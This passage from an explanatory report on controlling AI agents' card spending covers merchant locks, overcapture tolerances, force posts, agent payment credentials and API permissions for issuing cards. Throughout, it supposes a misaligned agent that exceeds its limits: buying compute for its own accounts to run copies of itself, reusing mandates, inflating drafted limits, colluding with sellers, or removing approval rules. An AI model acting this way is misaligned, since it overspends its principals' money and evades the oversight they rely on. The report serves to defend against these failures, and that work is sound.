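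Business cards already have something similar for reviewing purchases later. Merchants can pay lower fees if they submit "Level 3" data, which itemizes the goods in a sale. PayPal's *Fall 2025 Release Guide* (2025) lists Visa's small-business rates from January 2026. In the lowest tier, merchants pay 2.40% plus 10 cents with Level 3 data, compared with 2.65% plus 10 cents with the less detailed Level 2 data. The difference is $2.50 on a $1,000 sale, or $2 after a program fee of 0.05%. Visa planned to end the Level 2 discount in April 2026, after which merchants would need to submit Level 3 data to get a lower rate.

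Merchants usually send this data during clearing, after the issuer has approved the payment, so a lock at checkout can't use it. But it gives a reviewer evidence from a source other than the agent. The quality of the data varies. Visa now removes merchants that are "gaming the system" from the program, according to PayPal's *April 2026 Release Guide* (2026).

### An agent that may buy only software and cloud services

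Suppose a company wants its agent to buy a design tool directly from the tool's maker and computing time from the company's usual cloud provider. In Visa's manual, a merchant that sells software downloads may use code 5817 or 5818, while 4816 covers computer network and information services. The company could lock the agent's card to these three codes or to the two vendors. The table compares these locks with one that blocks only gambling and quasi-cash. It assumes that every merchant has the correct code and that each vendor uses one of the three codes.

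| Purchase | Does the company want it? | Block gambling and quasi-cash | Allow only software and network codes | Allow only the two vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design tool from its maker | Yes | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| The same tool through a general marketplace | Yes | Approved | Declined | Declined |
| Computing time for the company's cloud account | Yes | Approved | Approved | Approved |
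| Computing time at the same provider, for an account the agent opened | No | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Computing time from another provider | No | Approved | Approved | Declined |
| An online bet | No | Declined | Declined | Declined |

All three locks approve the charge for the account the agent opened. The authorization request identifies the cloud provider and the amount, but not the customer account that receives the service. An item check might not help, because the company has approved computing time and both accounts would buy just that.

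A card that works only for software and cloud services has limited appeal to an employee who wants to steal. A misaligned AI could want these goods more than almost anything else a company buys, because it could use them to run copies of itself, store data or pay for other AI models. If computing time costs $4 an hour, a $1,000 budget buys 250 hours. A perfect category lock would allow that purchase while blocking flights and jewelry, which the agent probably has little use for. Merchant category code 4816, for network services, also covers some public file-sharing services that Visa treats as high-risk. If a permitted seller also offers gift cards, the agent may be able to spend outside the category, as a later section discusses.

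The company can narrow the gap by opening the cloud account itself and paying the provider directly, without giving the agent a card that works there. The agent can then use computing time only in an account whose activity the company can inspect. It could still run unassigned work there, so someone has to compare the usage records with the assigned tasks. For software the agent buys by card, the company can get invoices directly from the vendor and check which customer account each one names.

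## Which charges can exceed the limit on a card?

Amount limits and merchant locks are both checked when a charge is authorized. By the time the charge clears, it is usually too late for the issuer to refuse it. According to Stripe's *Issuing transactions*, neither spending limits nor the card's status apply when a merchant collects on an approved charge, and such collections "always succeed".

### When the final amount is higher

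Card networks let a restaurant collect somewhat more than the issuer approved, to leave room for tips. The extra amount allowed is called the tolerance. If a charge goes over the tolerance, the issuer may charge back the excess. The table compares tolerances from Lithic's *Hold Adjustment Rules*, which lists Visa's figures for US consumer cards, and *Handle Overcaptures* by Airwallex, a payments company that also issues cards.

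| Purchase | Lithic | Airwallex |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants and fast food | 30% | 20% |
| Bars, taxis, hairdressers and spas | 20% | 20% |
| Hotels and cruises | Not listed | 15% |
| Car rental | Not listed | 15% or $75, whichever is more |
| Other remote purchases that the cardholder starts | Not listed | 15% |
| US fuel pumps | Up to $175 after a $1 check | Not listed |

Lithic warns that tolerances vary by network, region and card product, so a company needs the figures for its own cards. Published figures also conflict: Lithic gives a 30% tolerance for tips on online restaurant orders paid by Mastercard, while *MasterCard*, a help page from the restaurant software company Toast, still gave 20% in December 2025. Airwallex's 15% tolerance for other remote purchases matters most for agents, because it covers nearly everything they would buy.

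Suppose an agent has $100 left on its card and orders $100 of printed brochures online. The issuer approves $100, but shipping costs more than expected and the shop charges $120. The issuer pays the shop and takes $120 from the company's account, so the card ends up $20 over its limit. With a 15% tolerance, the company bears $15 of the excess and the issuer can charge back the other $5. If the agent had instead booked a $100 taxi ride and the driver had added a $20 tip, the company would bear the full $20.

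If the account holds only $100, its balance goes negative. Some card programs try to take the money from elsewhere. Greenlight, which offers prepaid cards, first tries the pot of money that fits the merchant, according to Greenlight's *What is a "settlement overage" or "force post"?*. A company that divides its money into pots for several agents should ask its provider which pot the excess comes from.

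An agent can't increase the total excess allowed by a percentage tolerance by splitting its purchases. Ten $100 charges that each run 15% over cost the company an extra $150, the same as one $1,000 charge that runs 15% over.

Fuel purchases can exceed the limit because the pump usually requests only $1 to check the card. Visa (2024) allows up to $175 of fuel after such a check in the United States, or $1,000 on its fleet cards. Until the pump reports the final amounts, ten purchases could count as only $10 against a spending limit while the company owes up to $1,750. Stripe holds $100 for each check by default, which reduces the possible excess. An AI agent has little use for gasoline, so the company can block the category code for fuel pumps.

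Hotels and car rental companies request approval for an estimated amount. Visa requires the estimate to be genuine and doesn't let the merchant include tips or possible damage. If a guest with a $100 approval orders $20 of room service, the hotel can request the extra $20, and the issuer can decline it. The tolerance still applies to the amount the issuer approved. For car rental, Fiserv reports that Visa planned to introduce a fee in October 2026 on amounts more than 15% above the approved total. The fee is 0.25% of that excess, or 25 cents per $100, so it is unlikely to deter such charges.

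Exchange rates can also change the final amount. Stripe converts a foreign purchase at the network's daily rate when it places the hold, but the amount isn't final until the merchant collects the money. One of Lithic's examples adds 3% to the hold for foreign purchases. The company using the card pays any difference, and it has little to dispute because the merchant charged the agreed price in the merchant's own currency.

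A merchant may also collect a single approved amount in parts. Visa allows this for airlines, cruise lines, US railways and online shops that ship an order in several parcels. The parts shouldn't add up to more than the approved amount, but an agent can overspend if the company's own ledger handles them wrongly. For example, a $100 order might ship as a $60 parcel and a $40 parcel. If the ledger treats the first charge as the end of the order and frees the remaining $40, the agent can spend that money before the second parcel's charge arrives, and the company pays $140 in total. Lithic's *Expiring Authorizations* explains that Lithic can prevent this by keeping a hold in place after a partial charge. Visa doesn't allow online shops to split charges this way on commercial cards enrolled in its Authorization and Settlement Match program, so a company could ask whether its agents' cards are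 enrolled.

### Charges the issuer never approved

A merchant can also submit a charge for clearing without authorization, or after the issuer has declined it. The industry calls this a force post. No percentage tolerance applies, because there is no approved amount to measure from. Lithic's spending limits can't block these charges. Galileo, another card processor, must post every charge that reaches it for settlement, including those with no matching authorization (Galileo's *Force-Post Simulation* uses a $30 charge as an example).

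Some force posts are legitimate. Alviere's *What is a force-post transaction?* describes a hotel that has already provided a room when the issuer declines the final charge for lack of funds. The hotel can still force the charge through and overdraw the account, and the issuer then has to recover the money from the cardholder. The developer sampoder, writing about the HCB card program, blames such charges for customers' negative balances and notes that HCB can't block them.

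The company pays an over-limit charge first and may recover the money through a dispute, but only if it notices the charge. Procurify, a spend-management platform whose cards run on Stripe, leaves customers to recognize and dispute illegitimate charges, according to its help page *Spending card (negative balance)*. Lithic says force posts that exceed the available balance are only "sometimes" eligible for a chargeback. Merchant Cost Consulting's *Industry News* reports that Mastercard began charging nine cents per force post in January 2026, but a fee that small adds little deterrent.

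A purchase on an airplane without an internet connection has a similar effect, because the terminal can't contact the issuer, which learns of the purchase afterward. Lithic's *Transaction Flow* notes that the issuer can sometimes charge back these payments too. Such offline payments are of little use to an agent that shops only online.

Charges that merchants collect late are more relevant. An authorization expires if the merchant doesn't collect in time, and the issuer releases the money it was holding. Visa allows 30 days for hotels, cruise lines and car rental companies, and five days for merchant-initiated charges such as subscription renewals, according to TD's *Changes to Visa Rules on Maximum Allowed Time Frames for Authorization*. If the merchant collects later than that, Lithic can't reject the charge, although the issuer may be able to dispute it. If the company has let its agent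 spend the released money in the meantime, it could pay twice what it meant to allow.

Card networks can also approve charges through stand-in processing, in which the network answers an authorization request because the issuing platform didn't answer in time. Stripe's *Issuing authorizations* describes a case in which Stripe declines a charge but the network approves it after a timeout or error. Stripe holds no money for that charge, but the merchant may still collect it. The whole charge could be over the card's limit, and the company would have weak grounds for a dispute because the charge counts as approved.

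Many companies don't have to accept this gap. The network declines charges during an outage for most of Lithic's customers, and only certain large customers can choose approval instead. Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025) also provide for cumulative limits in stand-in processing. An agent can't easily cause an outage at the issuer, but it might be able to disrupt a server that its own company uses to check charges. Stripe lets the company decide whether to approve or decline a charge when that server doesn't respond. It is safer to decline the charge and to keep the server out of the agent's reach.

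### Closed, expired and single-use cards

Closing a card stops new authorizations, but merchants can still collect on earlier ones. Suppose a company discovers that its agent is misusing a card with a $1,000 limit, after the issuer has approved $600 of charges that merchants haven't yet collected. Closing the card protects only the remaining $400. To save any of the $600, the company has to ask the merchants to cancel the orders, and quickly, because merchants usually collect within 24 hours on Stripe's cards.

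A single-use card has the same limitation. It works for one approval, but the merchant may collect slightly more than the approved amount, or collect in parts when it ships several parcels. A late charge or a force post can also arrive after the card has closed. The card still serves its main purpose of stopping the agent or a thief from making a second ordinary purchase.

Stripe approves recurring charges on expired cards, so a company that lets an agent's card expire may keep paying for the agent's subscriptions. To stop the charges, the company has to cancel the card or deactivate the cardholder. Each renewal still needs authorization and counts toward any limit. The problem is how long the spending lasts, since a forgotten $40 monthly subscription costs $480 a year.

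Replacing a card may not end a subscription either. Merchants often store a customer's card details for later charges, and Visa and Mastercard run updater services through which issuers can send those merchants a new card number or expiry date. These services help keep a company's subscriptions running when a card expires, but they can also move an agent's subscriptions to the new card when the company is replacing the old one because it no longer trusts the agent. The company should find out whether its issuer takes part, and also cancel unwanted subscriptions with the vendors. Issuers can also use Visa's Stop Payment Service to block recurring charges from a particular merchant.

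A vendor that offers a free trial of a subscription may check the card with a request for zero dollars. Stripe approves these checks by default if they pass basic security tests, and a company has to contact Stripe's support team to see them. Otherwise, the company might not learn that its agent has signed up for a service until the first charge arrives.

### How much an agent could gain

Suppose an agent has a $1,000 monthly limit and buys only software and cloud services. If every vendor collected an extra 15%, the company would pay $1,150. If exchange rates also moved against the company by 3% on every purchase, it would pay about $1,185. A designer could therefore plan for ordinary online merchants to charge up to about 20% above the card limit, provided the company doesn't release held money early and the network declines charges during outages. This margin doesn't cover usage bills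 that build up before the vendor charges the card. A later section discusses those bills.

The typical excess is probably much smaller. A software vendor normally knows its price at checkout, and Visa requires merchants to request authorization for the final amount once they know it. The agent can't collect an extra 15% itself, since only the merchant can submit that charge.

Even when the company pays too much, the agent may gain nothing. If an agent adds a $20 tip to a lunch order, the company loses $20 but the driver gets the money. The agent benefits only if the merchant supplies more in return, such as extra computing time. A misaligned agent that wants resources would usually gain more by spending the $1,000 it already has on things it can use.

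A seller cooperating with the agent could submit charges far above the card's limit and pass some of the value back to the agent. That loss has no percentage cap. But the seller would need an acquirer willing to process its charges, and repeated disputes would draw attention to both the seller and the acquirer.

### Reserves, alerts and disputes

A company can reserve extra money when the final charge is likely to exceed the authorized amount. Lithic introduced a tool for this in May 2026 (*New Hold Adjustment Rule Type Available in the Auth Rules API*, 2026). With a 30% buffer, a $50 restaurant charge places a $65 hold, and the issuer declines the charge if the account doesn't have $65 available. A new rule starts in test mode and changes nothing until someone activates it.

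The reserve helps keep the account from going negative, but it doesn't tighten the spending limit, because Lithic's velocity limits still count the charge as $50. A company that wants to pay no more than $1,000 at merchants with a 15% tolerance can set the limit at about $869, or about $769 for a 30% tolerance. Blocking restaurants, travel and fuel is simpler if the agent has no reason to spend money on them.

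Partial approvals cap charges more tightly where merchants accept them. The issuer approves less than the merchant requested, and the customer pays the rest another way or cancels. TabaPay, a payment processor, tells merchants that the issuer then has to pay no more than the approved amount, with no 15% tolerance.

Alerts can catch many of the charges that still exceed the limit. Lithic reports both the authorized and the settled amount of each transaction, and a force post appears with an authorized amount of zero. A company can flag any charge that settles above its authorized amount, has no authorization or arrives after its authorization has expired. An agent that buys only software at fixed prices should trigger few false alarms. The alerts should go to a person, since the agent may be the one filing the receipts, and they should continue after the card closes.

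Disputing a small excess may not be worth the effort. In the brochure example, the company could contest only $5 of the $20 excess, and the employee time needed to do so would probably cost more than that. Setting a lower limit is a cheaper way to deal with small excesses, but a large unapproved charge is worth disputing at once.

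## What do Visa's and Mastercard's agent credentials add?

The issuer can see from a card's limits how much an agent may spend, but not what the company asked it to buy. Visa and Mastercard want to add that information to the payment. Both offer agent credentials, which are payment tokens tied to a particular AI agent and to the permissions its user gave. A token stands in for the card number, and the network can refuse it if a payment falls outside the token's conditions. Visa's program is called Visa Intelligent Commerce, and Mastercard launched its own, Mastercard Agent Pay, in April 2025 (Mastercard, 2025).

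### Registering an agent

Visa registers the company behind an agent. According to Visa's developer documentation, the company gives its legal name, website and either a business number or details of its acquirer. It needs Visa's approval to move from a test environment to certification, and again to make live payments. It also joins the Visa Agent Registry Service, so that when the agent asks for payment details, Visa can check its digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. An intermediary can connect many smaller agent companies to Visa, and those companies then don't have their own Visa identifiers.

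Registration keeps out anonymous bots and shows which business is responsible for an agent, but it does not test the agent's goals. Visa describes the registered party as a single branded agent, so thousands of running copies presumably share one registration, and a misaligned copy would have the same keys as the others.

Mastercard also verifies agents before they can pay on its network, according to *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* (Fourez, 2025). Shops can recognize a registered agent through Web Bot Auth, an emerging standard in which the agent signs its requests to websites. The service that delivers the shop's web pages can check these signatures, so the shop doesn't have to write new code. The agent then enters its token in the ordinary card fields at checkout.

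To connect a card to an agent on Visa's system, the user enters the card details, and the issuer may confirm the user's identity with a one-time code or through its banking app. Visa gives the agent's company a token, and the company doesn't keep the real card number. The user also sets up a passkey, a login key stored on a phone or computer and typically unlocked with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. The company can't create a purchase instruction for a user who has no passkey unless Visa has approved an exception. The user's approval therefore comes from a device that the agent normally doesn't control. A company that lets an agent operate an employee's computer should have employees approve purchases on a different device.

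### From a request to a limit

Visa owns Cybersource, a payment platform that connects businesses to Intelligent Commerce. Cybersource's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) requires every purchase instruction to include an amount above which the payment should fail, an expiry time and a description. A preferred merchant, a quantity and a recurrence such as "weekly" are optional.

One of the guide's example customers wants men's black running shoes in size 10.5, with good ratings, for at most $150. Only the price limit has its own field. The color, size and ratings have to go into free text, which a computer can't check as simply as a number. Instructions can also be very broad. The format accepts the placeholder values in the guide's sample code, which set a $10,000 threshold and weekly recurrence and leave the merchant blank.

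Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft specification for recording what a user authorized, makes the same distinction explicit. Computers enforce limits on the amount, payee and merchant at the time of purchase, while brand, color and size only "provide informational context". The record has up to three signed layers. The first is a credential that lasts about a year and links the user to a key on the user's device. The second is an instruction that the user signs with that key. It lasts about 15 minutes if the user has approved an exact purchase, or between 24 hours and 30 days if the agent will choose alone. If the agent chooses alone, it adds the third layer by signing each final purchase, and that signature lasts about five minutes.

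Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for agents, shops and payment companies that works with different kinds of payment. Its signed instructions are called mandates. An open mandate sets limits while the agent is still shopping, and a closed mandate records the final purchase. Unlike Visa's instructions, AP2 mandates can list the product codes of the exact items the agent may buy.

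| Limit | Visa Intelligent Commerce | Verifiable Intent | AP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Maximum amount | Amount range and total budget | Amount range, plus a total budget for repeated payments |
| Merchant | Preferred merchant (optional) | Approved merchants and payees | Approved merchants and payees |
| Merchant category | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| Goods | Description and quantity | Allowed items, with details such as color for information only | Acceptable product codes and quantities |
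| Time | Expiry time | Expiry time | Expiry time and a range of payment dates |
| Repeated use | Recurrence | Recurrence | Frequency and maximum number of payments |

A company that wants a category lock would have to set it on the underlying card. Visa's separate controls for commercial cards cover merchant categories, locations, business hours and velocity limits.

The documentation for the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is inconsistent about units. Its *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but one example there gives 100.50, which looks like dollars. If two companies' software read the number differently, the limit could be wrong by a factor of 100, so a company should test a mandate with a small payment just above the limit.

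### Who checks the limits

When an agent requests payment details, Visa plans to compare the merchant and amount in the request with the user's instruction. It will then compare the merchant's authorization request with what the agent requested. According to Visa's product page, which describes the service as still in development, the second comparison requires a way to link the agent's identifier for a merchant to the acquirer's. Merchant locks on ordinary cards have the same problem with mismatched names.

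The issuer can verify the cardholder during enrollment. After that, it approves or declines each payment as it would for any card, so the card's velocity limits should still apply. The agent's software interprets the description, chooses a product and, in Cybersource's version, reports the outcome of the purchase, including the product details.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) gives the merchant a larger role, which is to check that the goods fit the mandate. The credential provider (the company that supplies the payment details, such as a digital wallet) checks the amount and the payee, as does the card network if it takes part. The merchant's payment processor then checks that the payment token belongs to this order. All of them must use conventional code for these checks, because a language model might get them wrong or be manipulated into skipping them. AP2 also treats the shopping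 agent as a potential attacker, which is the right assumption for a misaligned agent.

The checks are less independent if one company performs several of them, as AP2 allows. A company that makes a shopping agent could also run the wallet and the screen where the user approves purchases. AP2 also lets the agent's provider sign mandates with its own key instead of the user's. The signature then proves that the provider vouched for the user's consent, so a shop has to trust that the provider obtained it.

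### Shoes for under $120

Suppose a user wants a particular model of shoe, in red or blue, when its price falls below $120. The purchase would go through AP2 in these steps:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate allows one pair of shoes, in either color, from one shop. The payment mandate allows up to $120 on one card.
2. A screen that the agent's language model doesn't control shows the mandates to the user, who approves them with a fingerprint. Both contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them. The user then leaves.
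3. Two days later, the price drops to $112. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a list of the goods and the price.
4. The agent signs closed mandates that refer to the shop's list by its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the list.
5. The wallet compares the payment with the user's limits and issues a token. It may involve the card network at this point.
6. The shop checks that the shoes are on the user's list, its processor checks that the token matches the order, and the issuer authorizes the charge. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

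If the shoes cost $130, the wallet would not issue a token. If the agent put a pair of boots in the cart, the shop should reject the order. A shop that isn't sure it can meet the request can bring the user back to confirm. But if the user has no color preference, and the red pair costs $118 and the blue pair $95, the agent can buy the red pair and the purchase will pass every check.

The mandates can be this narrow because the user knows which shoes to buy. AP2's own sample mandate is similarly narrow, covering one pair of $199 sneakers from one merchant, with a $200 limit and a one-hour expiry.

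### Using the same mandate twice

A signature doesn't prevent a mandate from being reused. If the agent presents the $120 mandate for five different orders, each within the limit, five separate checks could approve a total of $600 unless someone keeps track of the earlier orders. AP2 forbids the agent from reusing a mandate for another order unless the previous attempt failed, but this rule doesn't stop an agent that ignores it. AP2 also has limits on the total budget and the number of payments, but a wallet or network has to keep running totals to apply them.

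Schrock (2026), in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, argues that a signed token alone can't enforce a budget shared by several copies of a system or handle repeated attempts safely. Schrock's company is proposing its own solution, but the argument doesn't depend on it. A copied mandate has the same valid signature as the original, so the signature can't show how much the agent has already spent. Issuers solve this problem with running totals, and a wallet that runs on several servers could face the same delays as issuers do. A company could lower the limit on the underlying card so that the issuer declines the excess even if the wallet's total is wrong.

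OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol uses payment tokens, each limited to a particular seller, a maximum amount and an expiry time. Stripe enforces these limits itself, so the seller doesn't need to check a signed mandate. A related system that Stripe launched with the internet company Cloudflare in April 2026 sets a default cap on what an agent can spend at each service provider in a given period, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Agent payment budget cap*. These caps add up across providers, so a company using the agent would still need a limit on the agent's total spending.

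### Where the credentials work in late 2026

Most companies that give agents a budget can't yet rely on these credentials, because the services are mainly for consumers. Basis Theory, which connects developers to both networks, lists the supported cards in *Agentic Credentials for Purchases*. Visa's service is live in the United States for consumer cards from most banks, but not for JPMorgan Chase-branded cards. It doesn't work with small-business or commercial cards, including Ramp's. Some foreign cards can be enrolled but may then fail at purchase. Mastercard's service is also live in the United States, but Basis Theory offers it only through a limited waitlist.

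The networks have announced wider coverage than this. PaymentsJournal's *Mastercard Upgrades Agentic Commerce Platform Ahead of the Holidays* reported in 2025 that Citi and U.S. Bank customers would get Agent Pay first, then all other US Mastercard holders by the holiday season, with other countries to follow. Fiserv has agreed to build Mastercard's framework into its merchant platform (PYMNTS, *Fiserv Integrates Mastercard Agent Pay Into Merchant Platform*).

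Visa announced Intelligent Commerce Connect, a single connection for agent developers and shops, on April 8, 2026. The Paypers' *Visa launches Intelligent Commerce Connect for agentic payments* reports that it was then in a pilot with seven named partners, including Amazon's cloud business AWS, and that Visa expected to open it more widely that year. A few days earlier, Visa and Ramp had extended their partnership to cover Intelligent Commerce, so Ramp's cards may gain access. These announcements name partners and countries but give no payment volumes, and a partnership can exist for months before many agents use it.

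The specifications also changed during 2026. Mastercard published Verifiable Intent in March as version 0.1. Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, and released version 0.2 at the same time. The new version added payments made while the user is absent, and Google's example is buying limited tickets, such as those for a concert, as soon as they go on sale. On April 28, FIDO announced a working group on how users delegate actions to agents and assigned its payments group to develop agent payment standards from AP2 and Verifiable Intent, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*. A company that builds on either draft will probably have to revise its software.

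### What the credentials improve

A narrow credential greatly reduces what a thief or a hijacked agent can take. Someone who steals a standing card with a $1,000 monthly limit may be able to spend the full amount across many shops. The shoe mandate allows only one pair of shoes for at most $120, and a thief would also need the agent's key to use it.

For detecting misalignment, the larger benefit may be better evidence of what the agent bought. An ordinary authorization request doesn't list the goods, and the agent often files the receipt itself. In AP2, the shop signs a list of the goods. Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates Extension* (2026), which adds AP2 to a shared standard for online checkouts, requires shops to sign both the price and the items. A reviewer could compare the signed list with the agent's description of the purchase. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology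 officer, argues that such records would let issuers, networks and merchants check what a user approved without relying on one company's private logs.

The reviewer still has to obtain the records. Basis Theory's service can't show what happened to a credential after the agent used it, and AP2 leaves dispute procedures and evidence storage to others. In a dispute, the mandate could help a company prove that an agent exceeded its instructions, but it could weaken the company's case if the agent followed them.

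A company using Basis Theory can revoke an agent's access quickly by removing the enrolled card, which makes all the card's active instructions unusable. Cancelling a single instruction through Cybersource is less suitable in an emergency, because the agent sends the cancellation request and the cardholder may have to authenticate first. The signature on a signed mandate also stays valid until the mandate expires, so if a company discovers on the second day that an agent with a 30-day mandate is misaligned, the wallet or network has to refuse the mandate for the other 28 days. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task. Neither revocation nor expiry reverses a charge that the issuer has already approved.

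### A valid signature on a bad purchase

A valid signature shows that a purchase fits the recorded instruction, which may be much broader than what the user wanted. Basis Theory's guide accidentally illustrates this. Its sample user approves up to $500 to "plan and book a trip to Europe", and the sample agent then requests payment details under the same instruction for two "widgets" from Amazon at $99.99 each. The widgets are placeholders, and Visa might well reject the request. But the purchase is under $500 and before the expiry date, so a check of only the amount and date would approve it. To reject it, someone would have to compare the widgets with the instruction's description.

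The agent also helps write the instruction. In AP2, it works out what the user wants and drafts the mandates, which the user then sees on the approval screen. A misaligned agent could propose a $1,000 limit for a task that needs $300, or add a product that serves its own ends to the list. The user can catch this by reading the mandate carefully. A later section discusses how often people do that. Companies can avoid some of the risk by having a person or a separate system set the limits before the agent drafts anything.

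A tighter instruction leaves the agent less room to divert money, but it also reduces the work the agent can do. If the company names the product, shop and maximum price, it has done most of the shopping itself, and the agent decides little more than when to buy. If the company asks for "software the design team needs, up to $1,000", the agent can do more of the work, but it can also divert almost as much as it could with an ordinary $1,000 card. The credential saves the most money on routine purchases from a known list, such as renewing ten subscriptions at fixed prices.

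AP2's standard limits don't cover the delivery address or the customer account that receives a service. Even with a precise list, a misaligned agent could therefore buy computing time for a cloud account it had opened itself, as it could with a merchant lock. AP2 lets developers define new limits if they specify what each limit contains and how to check it. A company could add a limit that names its own cloud account, but the provider would have to agree to enforce it.

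## Who can issue new cards or raise a budget?

A spending limit restricts an agent only if the agent can't change it. In most of the earlier examples, a person creates the agent's cards and sets their limits. But many companies automate those steps, and the software that creates the cards can itself be an agent.

### How software creates a card

Issuing platforms take instructions through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. On Stripe, one request creates a cardholder and a second creates a card for them. Either request can set spending limits, which later requests can change. Stripe's *Issuing for your business* describes the request that returns the card's number and security code.

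Each request includes a key, a secret string of characters that identifies the account. According to Stripe's *Restricted API keys*, any person, agent or system with the account's secret key can do anything in the account. A restricted key allows only the actions the company selects. Stripe's *API permissions reference* lists one permission for creating and updating cardholders and another for creating and updating cards. A company therefore can't use these permissions to let an agent create cards without also letting it raise the limits on existing ones.

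Stripe suggests that an agent could watch transactions and freeze a card that looks suspicious. Freezing a card is an update, so a key that lets the agent freeze cards also lets it raise their limits or create new cards. Giving the key to a small conventional program that does nothing but freeze cards, and having the agent call that program, is safer.

Agents often reach these APIs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI programs to outside tools. Stripe announced in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that its MCP server would stop accepting unrestricted secret keys from December 2026. Agents must instead connect through a user's login or a restricted key that the company using the agent has tagged as an agent's. Under the general list of supported requests, agents can read card data but not create cards, but Stripe's guide for agents describes accounts with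 additional access, where agents can create cardholders and cards. A company should check what its own account allows.

Lithic's *MCP Server* recommends storing the customer's API key in a file that the AI assistant can read. The sample file holds a test key, which can't spend real money, but with a live key the assistant could create real cards. *Package-level declarations*, the documentation for one of Lithic's software libraries, lists a request that changes an account's spending limits.

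### From one card to the whole account

An agent with one $500 card and no authority to change it can spend about $500. If the agent can also create $500 cards, it could empty an $80,000 account with 160 of them. If it can set the limits as well, it could empty the account with one card, in eight charges at Stripe's standing cap of $10,000 per authorization. If the cards draw on credit, the company's credit line, rather than its account balance, limits the total.

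If an agent can create *N* cards, each with a limit of up to *L*, the most it can spend is the smallest of *NL*, any shared limit it can't change, and the money or credit behind the cards. If it can create any number of cards, only the last two limit its spending.

Mercury designed its agent cards so that an agent can't both create a card and read its number. Through the API, an agent can create ordinary virtual cards but can't read their numbers, and it can read the numbers of agent cards but can't create them. Mercury reserves the restricted actions for its web and mobile apps, so an agent using the browser of a logged-in employee who manages cards could probably perform them.

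Other platforms use different controls. Reap's *Create card* requires a key with permission to create cards, and if the business uses approvals, the request waits for an approver. Brex's *Create card* requires spending controls on any card that has its own limit. This prevents an agent from accidentally omitting the limit, but the agent can still set a high one. Meow lets agents issue cards and relies on a separate set of controls for each agent.

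### Keys in the wrong hands

In a talk on building secure integrations, Stripe's Pranav Punjabi described a developer who used an AI coding agent to build a startup. The agent put the secret key to the startup's payment account in the website's public code, where attackers found it and began sending requests to the account. The case shows that an agent used to write code can end up with unrestricted authority over a company's payments, although outsiders misused the key, not the agent.

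Stripe's customers agree to bear the losses from a compromised key. A company whose own agent misused a key would presumably have an even weaker claim against Stripe.

Some protections against stolen API keys do little against an agent. Stripe's *API keys* recommends accepting requests only from known servers or networks. That would block a thief using the key from elsewhere, but not an agent running on the company's own servers.

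Replacing a key can also leave the agent with access for a while. Stripe lets the old key keep working for up to seven days so that the company can update its software. A company that replaces a key because it no longer trusts the agent should disable the old key immediately. It also has to cancel any cards the agent created, because the agent may already have their numbers.

### Separating requests from approvals

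Companies often require one employee to request a payment and another to approve it, so that neither can steal alone. Mercury's *Navigating approvals* describes settings that stop users from approving payments they initiated and that require two administrators for sensitive actions.

According to Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, a key tagged as belonging to an agent by default needs a person's approval to issue a refund, cancel a subscription, convert currency, or send money out of the account. Stripe's *Treasury for agents* likewise makes human review the default for any agent action that moves real money.

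As of early December 2026, Stripe's list of actions that can require approval doesn't include creating a card or changing its limit. In its description of API keys, Stripe says the default approval rules cover "account configuration changes", but its detailed list of defaults doesn't include any. So an agent with the card permission could apparently create a card with a $10,000 limit without approval, even though it would need approval to refund a customer $20.

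A company can add the missing approval by withholding permission to create cards from the agent. The agent would instead send its request to a separate program, which creates the card only after an employee agrees. The program could offer a few fixed choices, such as a $100 card for one month, so that the agent can't propose its own terms.

The company also has to protect the approval system. Stripe lets companies require a second person's approval before anyone invites a new administrator or changes an approval rule. Without that requirement, an agent with an administrator's access could remove the rule and then make its request without approval.

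A second AI agent is a poor substitute for a human approver. Separation of duties works on employees because two of them would have to conspire to get around it, whereas two agents with the same fault can get around it without conspiring.

### Limits that the company can't loosen

The platform's servers enforce shared limits and approval rules, but an agent with enough authority in the company's account can change them. Changing other limits requires the consent of the platform or the issuing bank.

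Cross River, an American bank that issues cards, describes several layers of control, all of which a charge must pass. The issuer sets authorization rules for the account, the issuer or a partner company sets rules for the card and default limits for the account, and the cardholder sets the card's own spending limits. The cardholder's limits help people budget, but they wouldn't restrict an agent that acts as the cardholder, because it could change them. As on Marqeta, recreating a lifetime limit resets its count, so the agent shouldn't be able to do that either.

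The table compares limits from several platforms.

| Limit | Who can loosen it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cross River's card spending limit | The cardholder | One card |
| Stripe's cardholder limit | Anyone with a key that can update cardholders | All of that cardholder's cards |
| Lithic's program-level velocity rule | The company running the program | Each card or each account separately |
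| Stripe's $10,000 authorization limit | Stripe, on request | Each charge |
| Wise's maximum profile limit | Wise | All of a profile's cards |
| The balance behind the cards | Anyone who can add money | Every card that draws on it |

On Lithic, a "program-level" limit is a rule that applies throughout the program, not a cap on the program's total. Lithic's example allows $400 a day in cash withdrawals on each card, so an agent with 50 cards could withdraw $20,000 a day. Applying the limit to each account instead caps the total only if the agent can't open more accounts. Lithic's default account limits don't apply to customers that approve charges on their own servers, so those customers need to set a shared limit themselves.

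Several platforms enforce maximums that their customers can't change alone:

- Stripe's *Treasury* limits US cards to $30,000 per transaction and per day, and a customer must give a business reason when asking for more.
- Galileo's *Account-Level Authorization Controls* describes limits that a customer sets with its bank for every account using a given card product.
- Highnote, another issuing platform, adds some rules to a card program that customers can't remove.
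- Priority Commerce's *Control Card Spend* checks each requested card limit against the program's maximum.

These outer limits are hard for an agent to change, but many of them apply to one charge, card or account at a time. An agent that can create cards could multiply a per-card maximum just as it multiplies its own $500 limit. The company can often change limits on total spending more easily, and so can an agent with its authority. Wise's shared profile limit is an exception because customers can adjust it but can't remove it or exceed Wise's maximum, according to Wise's *card management*.

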